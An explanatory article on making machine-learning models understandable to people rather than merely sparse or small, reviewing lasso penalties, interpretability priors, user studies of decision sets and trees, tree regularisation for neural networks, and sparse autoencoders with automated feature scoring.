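# Optimising machine-learning models for human understanding instead of for sparsity or size, and what this means for trusting accurate models

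## What does it mean to make interpretability an objective?

Interpretable machine learning studies models that people can understand. A model is a rule that a computer learns from examples and applies to new cases, such as predicting whether a mushroom is poisonous or whether a loan applicant will repay. Researchers who want an understandable model usually search for one that makes few errors and is small, because size is easy to measure. But a small model is not necessarily one that people understand, and understanding is much harder to measure than size.

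### From examples to a model

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) used a collection of 8,000 mushrooms as one of four test problems in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*. Each mushroom is labelled edible or poisonous and has 22 features, such as odour or cap colour, that the model may use to predict the label. Training is the search for a rule that reproduces the labels. A rule can do that by memorising the examples, so researchers keep some back and measure the share the model predicts correctly, called its held-out accuracy. The team trained its models on 80% of the mushrooms and tested them on the other 20%.

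The rule can take many forms. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, or coefficient, and adds up the products. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions (is the smell foul? does the stalk have a ring?) in which every path ends in a prediction. A neural network passes the features through layers of small units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple curve to the result. A network can have billions of weights, and one that large is the usual example of a black box. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, use that term for any formula that is too complicated for a human to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

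Held-out accuracy is calculated only from predictions and true labels, which is enough for some jobs. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traced the demand for interpretability to cases where the score does not fully capture the real goal. An employer wants hiring decisions to be lawful and ethical as well as productive, but nobody knows how to include lawfulness in an error score. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described a similar problem as "incompleteness" and argued that when the formal problem leaves something out, an explanation can make the gap visible. They exempted systems, such as postal-code sorting, whose mistakes have minor consequences or that have a long enough record in real use.

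### Interpretable to whom?

For Doshi-Velez and Kim, a system is interpretable to the extent that it can be explained to a human in terms they understand. This depends greatly on who the human is, since a clinician at a bedside has to understand a model quickly, while a scientist may have days to study it. They also guessed that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller and more opaque one. Interpretability also depends on the type of data. Rudin and colleagues point out that using few inputs is usually good in a model for tabular data but makes no sense in a model for photographs, which would then have to classify a scene from a handful of pixels.

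Interpretability is therefore best thought of as how well a particular person can understand a particular model for a particular purpose. The claim that "decision trees are interpretable" is incomplete without a reader and a task.

Some recent theory puts the reader into the mathematics. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, write the problem as minimising a model's error on condition that the model is interpretable for h, where h may be an expert, a group of people or another AI system. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) offers a definition of the condition itself. Let m be the model, h the reader's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the reader's. The model is interpretable for that reader if, for every input x,

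τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

Under this definition, a model is interpretable if running it and translating its answer gives the same result as translating the input and letting the reader reason it through. The definition is clear, but nobody can check it for every possible input, because even twenty-two features with two values each allow more than four million inputs. In practice interpretability comes in degrees, and the same paper treats it that way.

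Even for one reader with one task, "understand" covers more than one ability. Lipton called a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own, as when a node in a tree picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model can have either property without the other. Anyone can calculate a linear model's prediction from the values of three features, but if each feature is a complicated formula over dozens of raw measurements, the weights mean nothing to a doctor. A linear model with 5,000 plainly named features has meaningful parts, but too many for a person to work through in reasonable time.

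Giving features plain names doesn't guarantee that people will interpret a model correctly. In an example from Lipton, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

Simulatability is also ambiguous because it can refer to the size of the whole model or the work needed to make one prediction. A full decision tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but classifying one mushroom takes only ten, so checking one prediction is much easier than vouching for the whole tree. Lipton concluded that no family of models is inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

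*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that tested both abilities with mathematical formulas. For simulatability, respondents picked a formula's output from several options. For decomposability, they answered questions about how the formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval. The score for each was the rate of correct answers.

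An alternative to inspecting the model itself is to leave it unchanged and explain it afterwards, using a sentence in English, a map of the most influential pixels, or a small tree that imitates a large network. These post-hoc explanations don't reduce the model's accuracy, but they are separate from the model and can misdescribe it. Lipton discusses a system that describes a game-playing program's strategy by imitating what human players had said about their own play. Such descriptions can sound plausible and have little to do with how the program chose its moves.

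In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) write f for the model and E(f) for the information the user receives. A model is readable when E(f) = f. Faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, is then complete by construction, whereas somebody has to check the faithfulness of a post-hoc explanation.

### Penalty, prior and Pareto front

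A search for a readable model needs an objective, a quantity for the computer to make as small or as large as possible. Rudin and colleagues give the general form of the most common one:

minimise (average error of f on the examples) + C × (interpretability penalty of f),

sometimes with hard limits on top, such as a maximum depth for a tree. The constant C is an exchange rate. If the penalty is the number of leaves (end points) in a tree and C is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it cuts the error rate by more than one percentage point.

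Lage and colleagues start instead from a prior, a weighting over candidate models that does not depend on the data. The search looks for the model M that maximises

p(X|M) p(M),

where p(X|M) is the probability of the data X under the model and p(M) is the model's weight. An interpretability prior gives more weight to models that people find easier to understand. By ordinary Bayesian standards this is an odd use of a prior, which normally expresses how plausible a model is before the data come in, and ease of reading is not much evidence of truth. The arithmetic is the same all the same. Take the logarithm of the product and flip the sign, and it becomes −log p(X|M) − log p(M): an error plus a penalty.

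The lasso shows the two forms coinciding. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed it for linear models. In its penalty form it minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. When the features are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, the solution is simple: take each coefficient from an ordinary least-squares fit, move it towards zero by λ/2, and stop if it gets there. With λ = 1 and ordinary coefficients of 3.0 and 0.4:

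- 3.0 becomes 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the feature stays in the model.
- 0.4 is less than 0.5, so it becomes 0, and the feature drops out.

Keeping the small coefficient at 0.4 would reduce the squared error by 0.16 but add 0.40 to the penalty. Ridge regression, an older method that penalises squared coefficients, shrinks every coefficient by the same factor and sets none to exactly zero.

The same result follows from treating the lasso penalty as a Laplace prior on each coefficient β, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and a density proportional to exp(−|β|/b). *Bayesian Regularization* (2019) gives the conversion λ = 2σ²/b, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. A noise variance of 1 and a prior of width b = 2 therefore give λ = 1. The likelihood is then about 1.08 times as high at 0.4 as at 0, but the prior density is about 1.22 times as high at 0 as at 0.4, so the lasso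 drops the feature.

Tibshirani tried the lasso on measurements from men awaiting prostate surgery. Of eight clinical predictors of a blood marker, it kept three: cancer volume, prostate weight, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. The paper gives two motives for such a method, better prediction and easier interpretation. It reports errors for prediction and the number of zero coefficients for interpretation, on the assumption that fewer features make a model easier to interpret.

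One of the paper's simulations suggests some caution in interpreting the shorter list. Three of the eight features had a real effect, and each data set had only 20 observations. The lasso selected all three 95.5% of the time, but it selected those three and no others only 2.5% of the time. Such a list is good enough for computing a prediction by hand, but it would mislead someone who read it as the set of causes, or even as the set of features that matter.

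Penalties and priors both require someone to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for a simpler model. A Pareto front lets a person decide after the computer has found all the solutions on it. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) defines the front as the set of solutions in which no goal can improve without another getting worse, and applies the idea to prediction error and complexity. There can be more than two goals. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) minimises error, the number of features, the number of interactions between features, and the number of features whose effect changes direction.

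A front can also contain models that no weighted penalty would select. For example, three trees might have 2, 6 and 10 leaves, with errors of 20%, 17% and 10%. All three are on the front. If the penalty per leaf is below 1.75 percentage points of error, the largest tree scores better than the middle one, and if it is above 0.75 points, the smallest does. Every penalty falls in at least one of these ranges, so none selects the middle tree, though a user who can accept at most six leaves might want it. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (2019) reports the same problem for linear models.

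None of these formulations specifies how to measure interpretability. The penalty, the weight p(M) or the second axis of the front could be based on the number of leaves in a decision tree or on the result of an experiment with nurses.

### Three levels of evaluation, and why the cheapest one became the target

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted ways of measuring interpretability by how much they involve people. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the model's help, and compares the result with how well human-written explanations help. Human-grounded evaluation also tests people, but on a task simple enough for lay volunteers. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input, or work out what change to the input would change the output. Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people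 with a proxy computed from the model alone, such as its number of features or nodes.

Proxies became the usual target of optimisation for practical reasons. A study with people takes time and money, and often needs an ethics board's approval. A search needs a score for every candidate it compares, and even eight clinical predictors allow 256 different subsets, before considering the sizes of the coefficients. Running a user study for each would be impractical, whereas a computer can count features almost instantly. A proxy also turns a messy question about psychology into a problem that machine-learning researchers know how to approach. The lasso, for example, reduces to quadratic programming, for which standard methods exist.

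Work on interpretability can start from what a person understands and then substitute a proxy such as size, and the switch is easy to miss. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines simulatability by what a human can inspect and calculate, but ensures it for ordinary decision trees by limiting their depth. Subhash and colleagues define the complexity of an explanation as the mental effort it requires, but observe that the formulas in the literature measure size.

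Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people had already validated, but they also accepted them for immature methods and where experiments would be unethical. Anyone who claims that a new method is better because its models are sparser (have fewer non-zero parts) assumes that someone has shown that sparsity helps readers.

Such tests are rare, though how rare is uncertain. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found 128, or 0.7%, that tested their method on people. That figure is probably too low, because the team searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "user evaluation" and so missed papers that mention their study only in the body. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading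 conferences, in which one in five evaluated with users. In some of the untested papers that Suh and colleagues read, researchers argued that their models were explainable by design and therefore needed no experiment, which assumes what an experiment would check.

Researchers may be able to optimise more directly for understanding by using people's performance, or a measure learned from it, instead of the count of features. Lage and colleagues made one attempt, using response times in place of a formula for p(M). Whether this approach succeeds also matters for accurate models that nobody understands. If a problem has many models of nearly equal accuracy, known as the Rashomon set, an understandable one may be among them. If none is found, somebody has to decide whether a good record of predictions is reason enough to rely on a model that no one can follow.

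## Are smaller and sparser models easier for people to follow?

A researcher searching for the smallest model first has to decide what to count. Even a small decision tree can be measured in several ways, and it can be smaller than another tree by one measure but larger by a different one. Take two trees, each with seven yes-or-no questions and eight leaves.

One is a chain. Its top question sends half of all cases straight to a leaf and the rest on to a second question, which again settles half of them, and so on down to the seventh, which sorts whatever is left. Half the cases need one question, a quarter need two, an eighth need three, and the mean is

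1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + 5/32 + 6/64 + 7/64 ≈ 1.98.

The other tree is balanced, with one question at the top, two on the next level and four below that, so classifying any case takes exactly three questions. If each question in the chain is about a different feature, the reader needs to know seven features. In the balanced tree, all the questions on a level can be about the same feature, so three features may be enough.

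| Count | Chain | Balanced tree |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 7 | 7 |
| Leaves | 8 | 8 |
| Mean questions per case (path length) | 1.98 | 3 |
| Most questions for any case (depth) | 7 | 3 |
| Features | 7 | 3 |

The two trees have the same number of questions and leaves, so penalising either number cannot distinguish them. A penalty on mean path length selects the chain, while a penalty on depth or the number of features selects the balanced tree. A nurse who classifies patients one at a time would probably be quicker with the chain. But if every feature is a blood test that someone must order in advance, the balanced tree takes less work because it needs fewer tests. The chain also requires all seven questions for one case in 64, which matters if the rare cases are the ones a doctor most wants to check.

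Part of the conflict comes from confusing the complexity of a whole model with that of a single prediction. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) measures the model's complexity by its depth, nodes and leaves, and the prediction's by the conditions checked to reach it. Depth limits how many conditions a single prediction checks, but the whole tree can contain more. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) points out that even a tree of depth two can use three different conditions.

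Researchers can also reduce one measure of a model's complexity by increasing another that they do not report. The tree-building method in *Literati* (2026) allows more complicated questions than the usual comparison of one feature with one threshold. On the Rice data set, one of its trees with 20 leaves matched the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40. Whether the smaller tree is easier to read depends on how hard its questions are, which the leaf count does not measure.

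### What slows readers down

Two related studies tested which kinds of complexity matter to people reading decision sets, which are lists of if-then lines that a reader scans for the one that applies. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues recruited 600 people online for *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), and Lage, Chen and colleagues recruited 900 for an extended version, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019).

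Both teams wrote the decision sets by hand so that they could change one property at a time, and made them about aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In one version, the lines described an alien's food preferences. For example, an alien who is calm, or who is nodding while it is sunny, wants either spices or vegetables with grains. The other version had the same logical structure, but the inputs were symptoms and the outputs were drugs.

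The teams varied three properties:

- **Size:** between two and ten lines, with two or five terms in the output of each line.
- **New concepts:** between one and five conditions that recur in the set. Some sets gave each condition a name on a line of its own, such as "windy" for an alien that is checking the news or coughing. Others wrote the condition out in full wherever it applied.
- **Repetition:** how many lines mentioned the same input condition.

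The 2018 study had one task, verification, in which participants saw the inputs, the decision set and a recommendation, and decided whether the recommendation was consistent with the rules. The 2019 study added two more. In the simulation task, participants worked out a recommendation themselves. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one input would affect a recommendation's consistency with the rules. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, among people who answered correctly.

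| Change to the decision set | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more output term per line | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the inputs | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

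Every kind of added complexity tended to slow people down, but by very different amounts. New concepts slowed them much more than repetition, which had a small effect overall and, in 2019, one too small to distinguish from chance in either version. A complexity penalty could therefore reasonably give more weight to an extra concept than to an extra line.

A concept adds as much time as five or six lines in the 2019 results, but only as much as one or two in the 2018 results. This difference is unsurprising because the studies used different questions and layouts, but it means that neither ratio can be assumed to hold generally.

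Contrary to both teams' expectations, readers were 8 to 15 seconds slower when recurring conditions were given names. Naming a condition can shorten every line that uses it, so a penalty on word count could favour names even though they slow readers down. Each name adds a line to look up, but the 2018 team thought the effect was larger than extra lines alone would explain. Lage and colleagues suggested that separate definitions make the set harder to scan, and that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the disadvantage.

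Accuracy changed much less than speed. In the 2019 study, none of the changes to the decision sets, including making them longer, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy within the range tested. This is partly because the team told participants to put accuracy before speed, so a harder set would mostly slow them down.

Difficulty ratings mostly followed response times. On a five-point scale, increasing the number of lines from two to ten added about 0.4 points, while increasing the number of concepts from one to five added 0.7 to 1.0. The agreement between ratings and speed is weaker evidence because workers on the platform are paid per task, so they earn more per hour when they finish quickly.

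The samples also limit how far the results apply to other people. In the 2019 study, 367 of the 900 participants remained after exclusions for failing the practice questions or, in a few cases, taking very long over one question. Those who remained could already do the task, and nearly all were from the United States or Canada. Because the aliens' preferences were arbitrary, the experiments could measure how people handle the form of a rule but not whether its content made sense to them.

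### The task can matter more than the size

In the 2019 experiment on size, people took longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, by 14 seconds in the food version and 21 seconds in the medical one. Lengthening the model from two lines to ten added only about 8 or 9 seconds. The kinds of complexity that slowed people down were broadly the same for all three tasks, which is encouraging for anyone who wants general design rules, but the number of lines alone would not predict how long a reader needs, because that also depends on the task.

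Evidence from decision trees supports the same conclusion. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, collected answers to 98 questions from 69 people, some data-mining experts and some novices. The trees in the main tasks had 3 to 11 leaves and 2 to 4 branches at each node. The tasks included classifying cases with the trees, and the team recorded time, correctness and perceived difficulty.

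The most important influence was question depth, the team's term for how far down the tree a person has to go to find the answer. It depends on both the tree and the question, so a person can answer some questions about a large tree in two steps, while a question about a smaller tree may take seven. The result supports counting steps along a path rather than counting nodes, at least for readers who want one answer at a time. Someone who has to approve the whole tree needs to follow every path.

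Layout also makes a difference. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared three ways of presenting a predictive model. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats, who classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. The results favoured decision tables in which exactly one row applies to each case. This makes it hard to compare the sizes of models in different formats, because reading a row in a table is different from reading a node in a tree. The study does not show that larger models are better, because it compared formats.

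### When people prefer the longer model

Some experts have asked for a bigger model after seeing a small one. *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine* (Lavrac, 1999) describes decision trees that a program called ASSISTANT built for the early diagnosis of rheumatic diseases. The program had pruned the trees, cutting off branches that rested on unreliable patterns in the data, so that they would perform better on new patients. Their measured accuracy was significantly higher than medical experts' accuracy.

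A specialist who reviewed the trees called many of them unnatural and complained that they "didn't tell enough". The researchers explained the pruning and invited the specialist to put the missing branches back. The specialist preferred the enlarged trees even though they were less accurate. Rules from a different program, CN2, got a similar reception. Adding a rheumatologist's groupings of symptoms, such as a type of joint pain combined with the duration of morning stiffness, improved the expert's satisfaction only slightly.

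Lavrac reports that physicians often disliked short trees because a few features describe a patient too poorly to support a reliable decision. They responded better to a method called naive Bayes, which treats each symptom as a separate piece of evidence. A symptom's contribution to a diagnosis, in bits, is

log₂ P(diagnosis | symptom) − log₂ P(diagnosis).

If a diagnosis has a 10% probability initially and a 40% probability among patients with stiff joints, stiffness counts as two bits of evidence for it. A symptom that lowered the probability to 5% would count as one bit against it. The doctor sees each feature's contribution and the totals for and against. By the usual measure, this explanation is as far from sparse as possible because it uses all the available information, and the physicians liked it for that reason. They thought adding up evidence this way was close to how they diagnosed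 patients themselves.

The story of the enlarged trees provides little evidence about understanding, because it rests on one specialist's opinion, which Lavrac took from an earlier report. Nobody tested whether the specialist could predict the larger trees' output or find their mistakes. The story does show that a doctor may read a model to see whether it has considered the right things, and pruning removes the evidence needed to check this.

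*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, 2018) studied such preferences more systematically. It defines plausibility as how likely a user is to accept a model as an explanation for a prediction. The study found no strong preference for short rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains.

One proposed explanation for why people prefer longer rules is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. For example, "a bank clerk who campaigns for the environment" can seem likelier than "a bank clerk", though every case of the first is also a case of the second. If extra conditions make a rule convincing in the same way, people may prefer the longer rule because of this bias, so their preference is weak evidence that they understand it. A search that optimised for plausibility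 could then add convincing details that don't help people understand the rule.

The wider literature is hard to summarise, even on the direction of the effect. In a 2011 survey by Allahyari and Lavesson, 50 students compared pairs of models. Piltaver and colleagues cite it as evidence that more complex models tended to be less understandable, while Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can be more interpretable. Both could be right about different comparisons within the survey.

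### Counts leave out meaning

A simple case from *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* shows how a model can be as sparse as possible and still puzzling. The model predicts a child's age from height and weight, both rescaled:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight.

Children get heavier as they age, but this model, which has only two features, has a minus sign on weight that suggests heavier children are younger. As in Lipton's vaccination example, the sign depends on the model's other features. Here the other feature is height, and among children of the same height, the heavier ones tend to be younger.

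The order in which someone explains the model affects how easy this is to grasp. With neither feature, the mean squared error is 2.04. Introducing height first lowers it to 1.13, and adding weight lowers it to 0.25. Introducing weight first raises the error to 4.74, so the negative weight term alone predicts worse than using neither feature. Both explanations take two steps and end at the same formula, so they score the same on sparsity.

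The paper proposes adding up the errors after each step, with adjustable weights. With equal weights, the height-first explanation scores 1.13 + 0.25 = 1.38 and the weight-first one scores 4.99, where lower is better. A third explanation starts with a height coefficient of 1.70, adds weight, and then corrects the height coefficient to 2.12. Its three steps have errors of 0.60, 0.43 and 0.25, which add up to 1.28, so the longest explanation has the best score. This score is still a proxy calculated from the model and the data, and like any other proxy it would need to be tested on readers.

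Whether a new concept helps a reader may also depend on its meaning, which a count of concepts does not measure. The alien experiments used the word "windy" to mean coughing and checking the news, which no reader could have guessed. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which familiar intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster. A doctor who reads "sepsis" instead of a list of measurements has an easier task than a volunteer who has to memorise an invented definition.

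The meaning of an explanation also mattered in a more recent user study, *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025). People had to notice when a digital assistant was giving bad directions, with explanations that included small decision trees. A path through the tree deserved trust if it considered obstacles and the way to the goal, but not if it considered rush-hour traffic, which was irrelevant to the task. Good and bad advice differed in the subject of the questions along the path, even though the paths could be equally long.

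In the same project, the team added one question and two leaves to its tree between two studies, and a pilot with 12 people found no significantly different trends. The team changed the written explanations at the same time, and 12 people are too few to rule out an effect, so the pilot provides very little evidence about whether size matters.

### What size is still good for

At some point, a model becomes too large to follow. Narayanan and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone would consider a tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with five. They cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. An item can be a familiar group, so the nine letters CIAFBINSA are easy to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Miller's argument is therefore a reason to keep models small, but also not to measure their size by counting raw symbols,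 because the number of items in a model depends on what its reader already knows.

The experiments support using size as a limited guide to how easy a model is to follow. People took longer to respond when there were more lines, output terms or concepts, and none of these effects clearly reversed between the food and medical versions. In an experiment on housing prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people also simulated longer models less accurately. If a tree with ten leaves is nearly as accurate as one with thousands, researchers can choose the smaller tree without running an experiment.

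Counts are reproducible as well as easy to make. Two laboratories that count the leaves of the same decision tree will get the same number, whereas estimates from the two studies of decision sets differed more than threefold on how much harder each extra line made the food version.

These advantages are greatest when the candidate models have the same form and differ a lot in size. They are smallest when the models are closely matched, as with the chain and the balanced tree, whose ranking depends on what is counted. Lage, Ross and colleagues have shown in simulations that optimising the wrong proxy can put models in the wrong order.

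### Counting the steps a reader would take

One response is to keep using a proxy but choose it with a particular task in mind. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, did this for neural networks, with simulatability as the goal. Their method, tree regularisation, penalises a network according to how many questions a decision tree needs in order to imitate it:

1. Run the current network on a set of training examples and record its yes-or-no predictions.
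2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those predictions, and prune it.
3. Count the questions each example passes through in the tree, and take the average.

Training then minimises the network's prediction error plus λ times this average path length. The team considered using the total number of nodes instead, but thought it might penalise accurate trees with short paths for most examples and more complex logic for a few outliers. The chain is an extreme example of such a tree.

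Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. This requires knowing how the objective changes with each weight, and building a decision tree does not provide this information. So the team trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, using 50 to 100 sets of weights whose true path lengths they had calculated. They added random weights to get more examples and discarded old examples as training progressed. The estimate is smooth, so gradient descent can use it.

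Wu and colleagues compared their penalty, tree regularisation, with the lasso penalty and the squared penalty of ridge regression, both applied to the network's weights. They scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On artificial data, tree regularisation reached an AUC near 0.9 with an average path of 10 questions. Networks with the other penalties needed average paths of more than 25 questions to reach the same AUC.

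On records from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, the gain was 0.05 to 0.1 AUC for paths of 2 to 10 questions. Ordinary decision trees trained directly on the data usually could not match the combination of accuracy and short paths either. Making a network's weights few or small evidently does not guarantee that its behaviour is easy to describe.

The tree agreed with its network on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the prediction. Agreement was 81% for deaths in hospital, so a doctor who followed the tree by hand would get a different answer from the network for almost one patient in five. Path length does not measure how faithfully the tree imitates the network.

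The team showed two of the sepsis trees to a clinician, who said they helped him understand what the models might be doing. He found it sensible that the tree for mechanical ventilation used breathing rate and blood gases. The tree for deaths in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with it, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. The small tree made these predictions visible, but recognising them as odd required medical knowledge.

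Wu and colleagues describe trees with average paths of up to 25 questions as small enough to simulate by hand, but they did not time people or score their answers. Path length is a reasonable proxy for how easily people can simulate a tree, though the evidence from readers covers only the short end of the range. The questions in Piltaver and colleagues' survey went no deeper than seven, and the decision sets in the alien experiments had at most ten lines besides any definitions.

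## Does sparsity make neural networks easier to understand?

Wu and colleagues explained their network through a decision tree whose predictions did not always match the network's. Mechanistic interpretability tries to avoid this problem by explaining the network's own parts. Researchers look for parts that match ideas a person would recognise and trace how they connect. They have mostly used sparsity as their objective too, but they measure it differently, by counting the units active on a given input or the connections in the network.

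### Why single neurons looked unreadable

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. As the model processes text, each of its units, or neurons, produces a number called an activation. If a neuron had a high activation only for text about boats, a researcher could label it "boats" and move on to the next neuron.

Many neurons, however, seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic concluded from such neurons that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

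The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. Two neurons, for example, can hold three concepts:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The two numbers together identify the concept, but neuron 1 on its own responds to all three. The scheme fails when several concepts are present at once, because their patterns add up and become hard to tell apart, so it works best if each concept is rare. That gave researchers a reason to look for sparsity. If only a few concepts are present at a time, describing the activations with only a few features at a time might recover the concepts the network uses.

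### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo superposition. It takes a list of activations x from the language model, converts it into a much longer list of features f, and then rebuilds the original list from those features:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights that the autoencoder learns. Each column of W₂ is the pattern of activations that one feature stands for, and the full set of patterns is called a dictionary. Training minimises

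‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the lasso penalty, applied to the features' activations instead of a linear model's coefficients. Designers usually fix the length of each column of W₂. Otherwise, training could halve every activation and double every column, which would reduce the penalty without making the activations sparser.

Another version drops the penalty and minimises only the reconstruction error. For each input, it keeps the k largest features and sets the others to zero, so the designer can choose the number of active features directly.

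In both versions, the training objective depends only on the activations and the autoencoder, not on whether a person can say what a feature means.

### How the penalty can reward the wrong feature

Suppose the language model represents "starts with S" by a pattern s and the word "short" by a pattern w. Both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The activations for "short" are then s + w, because the word always starts with S. Two dictionaries can reconstruct them perfectly:

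- **Separate features, s and w.** "Short" activates both at strength 1, so two features are active and their activations add up to 2.
- **A merged feature, s and (s + w)/√2.** "Short" activates only the second, at strength √2, so one feature is active and the sum is about 1.41.

With λ = 0.1, the penalty for "short" is 0.20 with the separate features and 0.14 with the merged one. The penalty for other words that start with S is the same either way, so training favours the merged feature. Fixing the number of active features also favours merging, because it lets another feature be active, which can reduce the reconstruction error.

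In the merged dictionary, the first feature is active for "snake" and "silver" but not for "short". A researcher who reads the passages that activate it will label it "starts with S", which fits every one of them. The exception is visible only in passages where the feature should be active but isn't. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and found it in autoencoders trained on real language models. It would matter in a safety monitor if, for example, a feature for weapons turned off whenever the text mentioned a rifle.

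### Scoring features with a language model

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to check by hand, so researchers automate the check. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of it. A second model, the judge, receives the description and some new passages and predicts which of them activate the feature. In a harder version, called simulation, the judge estimates the activation at every token. The score measures how well the judge's predictions match the real activations.

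The same procedure works for neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in an open language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and describe what the neurons do. With a description, a judge could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching neurons off made the language model's predictions worse. Where neurons were strongly active, substituting activations that a judge had estimated from the descriptions undid 73% of the damage that such a substitution could undo at best. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

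The 95% is less impressive than it appears, because random text is easy to rule out. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "American states" would usually be good enough, since few random passages mention any state. A test with passages about Utah and Texas would show that the description is too broad. Random passages are also unlikely to reveal feature absorption, because few of them contain the missing word. Simulation is more demanding, because the judge has to predict the strength of the activation as well as recognise the topic.

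These scores come closer to measuring understanding than a count of active features does, because they test whether a reader can use a description to make correct predictions. But the reader is a language model, and a person might do worse or fail on different cases.

### Sparsity and reconstruction don't settle usefulness

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures, including automated interpretability, how cleanly features separate different concepts, and practical tasks such as removing knowledge from a model. Better sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably lead to better practical performance.

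The Matryoshka autoencoder did slightly worse than other designs on the usual proxies, sparsity and reconstruction, but much better at separating concepts. A researcher who selected autoencoders by those proxies alone would have rejected it. It trains a small dictionary inside a larger one and requires the small one to reconstruct the activations by itself. The small dictionary has no room for a feature for every word, so training favours keeping general features such as "starts with S" intact.

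A control experiment also raises doubts about automated scores. Researchers set the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to random numbers, so the networks had learned nothing from text. They then trained sparse autoencoders on these networks. The resulting features had automated interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained networks. One possible reason is that text is itself sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the possible words and topics, and a random network may preserve much of that structure. Some features of the trained networks clearly came from learning, but the average scores did not show which. A feature can therefore score highly because it is easy to describe, even if it does not reveal how the network works.

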